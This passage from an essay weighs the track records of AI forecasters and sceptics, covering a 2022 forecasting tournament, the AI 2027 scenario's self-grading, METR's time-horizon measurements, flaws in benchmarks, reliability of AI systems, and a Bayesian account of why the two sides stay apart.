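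The most careful test of sceptical forecasts comes from a tournament on threats to humanity, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran between June and October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised them, with prizes for accuracy and good explanations. The arguments brought the two groups little closer to agreement, but the tournament also included short-term questions, many of which now have answers.

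The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to what happened by the summer of 2025 on four AI questions. Three questions are about scores on standard tests, and the last is about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
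| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. Across all the subjects in the tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about some climate technologies, such as machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about all technology. Superforecasters do well on most questions by starting from how often similar things have happened before, but in 2022 there was little precedent for what language models were about to do.

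Four questions make a small sample, and they are not independent, because all of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly between 2022 and 2025. A forecaster who misjudged that would get all four wrong, so the errors are closer to one large mistake than to four. The tournament also closed a month before ChatGPT came out.

That excuse doesn't apply to later forecasts. The institute now surveys panels of experts regularly, and says recent results suggest that the median expert still substantially underestimates progress on AI tests. People who have already underestimated progress several times should by now be overestimating it about half the time.

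### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

One forecast of rapid change has also had its first assessment. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo already had a good record. In a 2021 essay on the years to 2026, he correctly predicted much about the spread of chatbots, and when he was wrong, it was sometimes because he expected progress to be slower. For example, he expected AI to match expert players of the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but a system from Meta was competing with strong human players in 2022.

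In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Where they could measure progress, they found it was very roughly 65 per cent as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario predicted that AI agents would solve 85 per cent of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best score that summer was about 75 per cent. They judged most of the predictions without numbers to be on schedule.

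Like Kurzweil's, this was a self-assessment, but the published figure counted against the forecast. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of the predicted pace, the superhuman programmer would arrive in about March 2028 instead of March 2027, and superintelligence around May 2029. But the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research. The delay would grow if that feedback turned out weaker than assumed, and its strength can't be inferred from an early lag.

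Compared with the tournament forecasts, the result counts against both sides. The people who expected extremely fast progress overestimated it by about half. Most of the superforecasters, who have the best general forecasting record, gave the actual outcome less than a 10% chance.

### Driverless taxis and radiologists

Sceptics do much better when the forecast is about people using a technology. On 1 January 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, some running to 2050. He published the first of his yearly gradings in *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He too grades his own predictions, but the dates make it easy for readers to check them.

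He expected driverless cars to spread much more slowly than the companies building them predicted. In April 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2025 Waymo, which ran the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had about 2,500 cars. The technology worked and passengers liked it, but each new city took months of mapping, testing and negotiation.

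In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because it was "completely obvious" that AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. He was partly right about the technology, since software now matches radiologists on many narrow tests. But American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology in 2025. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and doctors order more scans when they become cheaper.

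The advocates' claim to a good record holds only for predictions of measured progress in computing. Forecasters who extended past trends there have usually done well, and since about 2021 those who expected AI test scores to rise very quickly have been more accurate than those who did not. Predictions about homes, bodies, roads and workplaces have mostly come true late or not at all, and someone who simply doubted them would have a better record on them than Kurzweil.

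Neither record is a safe guide to whether an intelligence explosion or a singularity will happen. The forecasts that can already be checked, of trends whose curves would turn vertical, have failed. Henry Adams's straight line to infinity never appeared, and population departed from von Foerster's curve long before the doomsday it predicted. But forecasts of an event that can happen only once will always have a record of failure until it happens. Inventors had been promising powered flight for generations by October 1903, when *The New York Times* suggested that it might take between one and ten million years, but the Wright brothers flew that December.

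## Does the improvement of AI answer the doubters?

Many accelerationists reply to their critics that AI keeps getting better. Sceptics have repeatedly named something that machines would not do, such as getting an A in an economics exam, and machines have then done it. Mathematicians and programmers have written tests meant to challenge AI systems for years, and the systems have mastered them within months. One mistaken prediction proves little, but since 2021 most of the mistaken predictions about test scores have been too low, and the scores have risen steeply. These accelerationists conclude that anyone who names the next thing AI can't do should expect to be wrong too.

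### From four minutes to a working week

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times. METR finds the horizon by fitting a curve to the results that gives the model's chance of success at each task length. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI system works on them. The system is usually several times faster than a person.

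The first five figures in the table come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee 2026). The last comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal 2026), which cites the news site The Information.

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
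| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon grew 600-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, doubling about every four and a half months. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time was about seven months since 2019, but only 89 days since 2024. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months.

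AI's progress has surprised even specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls predicting on 14 January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance of more than 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and she decided that her forecast had been much too conservative.

### Tests that did not last

Epoch AI's capabilities index can still compare models after they have mastered its easier tests. According to Epoch, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 to 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The points mean little by themselves, but Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that a five-point rise has corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon. Since 2024 the best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year, which would mean a doubling every four months. This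 agrees well with METR's results, but the agreement is limited evidence because both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that take experts hours or days to solve. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reports that the best systems went from solving about 10 per cent of them to about 25 per cent in less than a year. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder section, Tier 4, and the best system at the time solved about 5 per cent of it. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that 14 months later, in September 2026, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 and solved the last problem that no AI had solved.

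The ARC-AGI tests consist of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for machines. The newest, ARC-AGI-3, puts the player into unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, says people can solve every game. When it released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 63 per cent in September.

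The most dramatic claim comes from the newsletter writer thezvi, whose *AI #196* reported in November that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The first version of the proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and Anthropic has since used Claude to reduce it to 76,000. One newsletter is weak evidence for such a large claim. If mathematicians confirm the proof, doubters will no longer be able to say that AI only solves problems whose answers people already know.

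### Noisy clocks and faulty questions

For much of 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the newest models. Lee reports that the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could do some of the hardest tasks METR had. In May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks, so this criticism no longer applies. But long tasks are expensive to time. In January METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks it thought would take a person at least eight hours.

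The choice of tasks also affects the measured trend. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55 per cent and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a plausible consistent error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Yet the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. If every recorded time were twice as long as it should be, GPT-4's horizon would fall from four minutes to two and Astra's from 40 hours to 20, but Astra's would still be 600 times as long as GPT-4's.

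Only an error that grows with the length of the task can change the doubling time much. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR introduced one by giving the harder tasks to stronger professionals. They would have finished sooner than other professionals, so the long tasks would look shorter than they are. Correcting for this would make progress look faster.

Other tests are faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI checked 138 problems that AI models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test. According to The Decoder, the marking software rejected correct solutions to at least 59 per cent of these problems, which makes scores too low. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the test's problems, which makes their scores too high.

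Epoch found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and published a corrected set in June 2026, so the scores of 5 per cent and 97.6 per cent come from different versions. The change of version can't explain the improvement, because even if the errors had made 42 per cent of the old problems impossible to get right, a perfect solver would still have scored 58 per cent.

Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees and remembers. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the same day with one that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory. The lower score is the fairer comparison with other companies' models, but the higher one is relevant to what customers can get done, since they use a model together with its software. Both are far above the 0.5 per cent of six months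 earlier.

These doubts make the exact horizons unreliable, but they do not account for the steep rise. For the rise to be an illusion, the errors in METR's measurements would have had to grow about 600-fold between GPT-4 and Astra, and nobody has found an increase close to that.

### A steeper exponential

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that data on models released up to March 2025 fit exponential growth much better than hyperbolic growth. Doubling times have since become shorter, but the figures look more like a single change of pace around 2024 than the continuing acceleration of hyperbolic growth. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November is no shorter than the 89 days METR estimated in January, though the two figures are hard to compare exactly because they come from different sets of tasks.

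The time horizons have not levelled off either. METR declines to fit an S-curve to them because small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. Modis had the same difficulty with transistors.

One sign that AI progress was levelling off turned out to be misleading. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it for particular tasks. OpenAI has published how well its models predict text they have not seen, and thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differed little on this measure. AI still progressed in that time because developers had found another method, rewarding models for solving problems with checkable answers. This is a small example of Kurzweil's cascade, in which one technique takes over as another stalls. Prediction has improved again since GPT-5.3, so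 the first technique has not run out. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that it had little unseen text to test on.

### Tidy tasks and real work

A more serious objection is that most work is unlike these tests. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks can be marked by a computer, involve no other people, and rarely punish mistakes. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real work, and has found that AI systems do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

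The November update therefore included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI models had to design new tests for METR, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Naam compares the tests with data on real research tasks at two AI companies. He estimates that AI can manage tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80 per cent success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an adjustment for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on the tests are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one.

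A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so AI would close it in about 18 months if its performance on real work improved as quickly as METR's horizon. Naam denies that it is improving that quickly, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the trend in the tests would predict. Four months at one company is a short record, but it is the right kind of evidence for this question.

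OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more hopeful account of the same company. Between March and October, its AI agents' success rate on tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent. Their results earlier in the year had looked flat to Naam. The new figures do not contradict his 16-minute figure, because a system can do nearly half of all three-hour tasks and still fail one in five short ones if many failures have little to do with length. The agents did much better at some kinds of work than others, with success rates of 79 per cent for monitoring a training run and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that apparently finished work can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

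### Better AI and the four claims

All this is strong evidence that AI will keep improving fast, the first of the four claims that people treat as one. The trend has lasted since 2019 and through changes of method, and it appears in tests that different organizations designed. If METR's horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would go from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. That may not happen, but a sceptic who expects progress to stop next year now needs a specific reason.

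The tests are weaker evidence of whether AI speeds up its own development, since a model could get better because people worked harder on it. METR looked for more direct evidence by spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's own version of the capabilities index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives METR's overall estimate, which is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast, with a range of 1.3 to 3. METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

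This is the best evidence that AI is accelerating AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warns that the index covers easily checked tasks, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by higher spending and other inputs.

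The best score on Epoch's public index has risen at a nearly constant rate since 2024, so the index does not yet show any acceleration across the industry, though unreleased models may change that. Even a confirmed doubling of Anthropic's pace would not be an intelligence explosion, because in an explosion the pace would have to keep rising. If the pace doubled once and stayed there, ten years of progress would take five.

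Test scores are even weaker evidence about the economy, because growth also depends on bottlenecks and on how quickly firms adopt AI. In *AI #196*, for example, thezvi reports that purchases by AI agents grew 80-fold in three months without affecting the overall economy, because they started from almost nothing.

The scores are weakest as evidence for a singularity. METR's curve is exponential, so it never becomes vertical. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, thinks people might not notice crossing the threshold, just as someone falling into a large black hole notices nothing at its edge. If he is right, neither high scores nor seemingly normal daily life is much evidence about whether people have crossed it.

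### Right half the time

Sceptics who accept that AI has improved often say it is still too unreliable. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* considers a system that succeeds at 16-hour tasks half the time. Such a system would be very useful to a researcher who checks the results, but a disaster for a company that sends them straight to customers. That company would need a success rate between 95 and 99.9 per cent.

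Suppose a task takes a researcher ten hours, and checking an AI system's attempt takes one. If half the attempts fail and she has to do those tasks herself, she spends an average of six hours per task, a saving of 40 per cent. This assumes that she notices every failure.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to do without her. In the simplest form of the curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

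*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50 per cent and, in Naam's version of the chart, about four hours at 80 per cent. Those two figures make *k* equal to 1, and the other lengths follow.

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 16 hours |
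| 80 per cent | 4 hours |
| 95 per cent | 51 minutes |
| 99 per cent | 10 minutes |
| 99.9 per cent | 1 minute |

The bottom rows are extrapolations. METR says it would need many more short tasks to measure a 99 per cent horizon. Still, the rows show why one person can be astonished by an AI system that another won't trust to answer a customer's email.

Unreliability might only delay the effects of AI. METR has found very similar trends at success rates of 50 and 80 per cent, and expects the same at higher rates. If the one-minute horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours in under three years. But that calculation applies to METR's tidy tasks, and Naam's figures suggest that AI is improving more slowly at real work.

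Failures matter less when people can predict them. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably succeeded at could leave those to it.

### No single ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, reject the idea that AI is catching up with people. The Week quotes them as saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". AI already far exceeds people at some tasks but fails at others that a child can do. They think people overlook this because the systems sound like us, so it is easy to imagine a mind behind the words.

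METR's results partly support the doubters. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended METR's measurements to other activities, including self-driving and using a computer, and METR now expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. So a claim that AI has "a horizon of a week" is true only of certain kinds of work, mostly in software.

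However, METR found similar exponential trends in those other activities. Suppose AI can manage 40-hour tasks in programming but only two-minute tasks in some other job. If both horizons double every 3.6 months, the second will reach 40 hours about three years after the first. Human and machine abilities may not fit on a single scale, but AI could still be improving at many different things. Riemer and Peter's objection is a good reason not to say that AI has passed or is about to pass human intelligence in general. It is a weaker reason to expect slow change, because a machine with very uneven abilities can still be enormously useful.

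An article in Prospect argues that the industry has reduced general intelligence to whatever it can measure and grade, leaving out abilities such as empathy. Early AI researchers made a similar choice when they treated chess as a hallmark of intelligence. Current training methods strengthen this objection. Developers now train models by rewarding answers that a computer can mark, and most tests use questions that can be marked the same way. The tests therefore cover the abilities that training improves most, so higher scores overstate progress in other abilities.

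Learning on the job is one of the abilities that the tests mostly leave out. Bostrom compares using current AI to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". METR likewise compares its horizons with what a new employee or outside contractor could do, since the people it times are new to the project. Someone who has worked on a project for years may need far less time for the same task.

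### Why the argument persists

The new evidence has not brought the two sides together. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes two attempts to narrow the disagreement. In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 per cent, and the median AI expert said 25. Participants debated the question, and the institute offered prizes for predicting the other group's answers. After the debates, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 per cent, while the experts' stayed at 25.

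The institute thought people might not have had enough time, since the tournament covered dozens of subjects, so it brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and had them study the opposing case for 20 to 80 hours over two months. They had to summarize their opponents' main arguments well enough to satisfy them. The group's forecasts did not converge either.

The article, by a sceptic who has been debating explosive growth for years, describes the arguments on both sides as weak. Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, for example, persuade only people who already accept the assumptions behind one of them. With only weak arguments to judge by, people stay close to their starting beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

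Bayes' rule shows how this works. To apply it, we convert a probability into odds, multiply them by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, and convert the result back. Suppose some evidence is two times likelier if the accelerationists are right than if they are wrong. Someone who starts at 5 per cent has odds of 1 to 19, which become 2 to 19, or 9.5 per cent. Someone who starts at 25 per cent has odds of 1 to 3, which become 2 to 3, or 40 per cent. The table continues the calculation with further evidence of the same strength.

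| Independent pieces of evidence | Starting at 5 per cent | Starting at 25 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 17 | 57 |
| 3 | 30 | 73 |
| 5 | 63 | 91 |

Both people have responded correctly to the same evidence, yet the gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to about 43 after three pieces, and shrinks only later. The pieces also have to be independent, and five records set by the same model on five mathematics tests count for little more than one.

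Weak evidence cannot be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters lowered their estimate from 5 to 2.5 per cent. We would expect that change from someone who thought arguments this good were about twice as likely if the accelerationists were wrong as if they were right. Experts who judged the arguments the same way would have gone from 25 to about 14 per cent. The experts' estimate did not change, so the two groups must also have disagreed about how strong the arguments were.

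The same rule explains why AI's improvement persuades some sceptics and not others. Suppose an accelerationist would have given Astra's results a 90 per cent chance in advance. Moll and Imas, who accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, might have said 80 per cent. The results are then about 1.1 times more likely on the accelerationist's view than on theirs, so someone who agreed with them and gave explosive growth a 5 per cent chance should raise that estimate to less than 6 per cent. A sceptic who doubted explosive growth because he expected AI to stall might have given the same results a 10 per cent chance. They are nine times more likely on the accelerationist's view than on his, so he should raise his estimate of explosive growth from 5 per cent to about 32.

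Fisher and Severini argue that the dispute is less about the technology than about history. They think the two sides differ on whether intelligence can exist outside a living body, how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast technology, and what path technological change tends to follow. They say people answer these questions more with metaphors and rules of thumb than with technical knowledge, so they want historians and others outside computer science to count as experts too.

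Since Fisher and Severini wrote in January 2025, part of the dispute has become measurable. People then argued about whether AI could do a programmer's week of work, and METR can now test it. Their account still fits the disagreement over growth. People who think mainly of the past 150 years, when American growth stayed close to 2 per cent a year through electricity, cars and computers, expect AI to leave growth at about the same rate, while those who think of the past ten thousand years note that growth has sped up enormously before. Both are right about the history, and higher scores on mathematics tests do not help settle which part of it AI will resemble.
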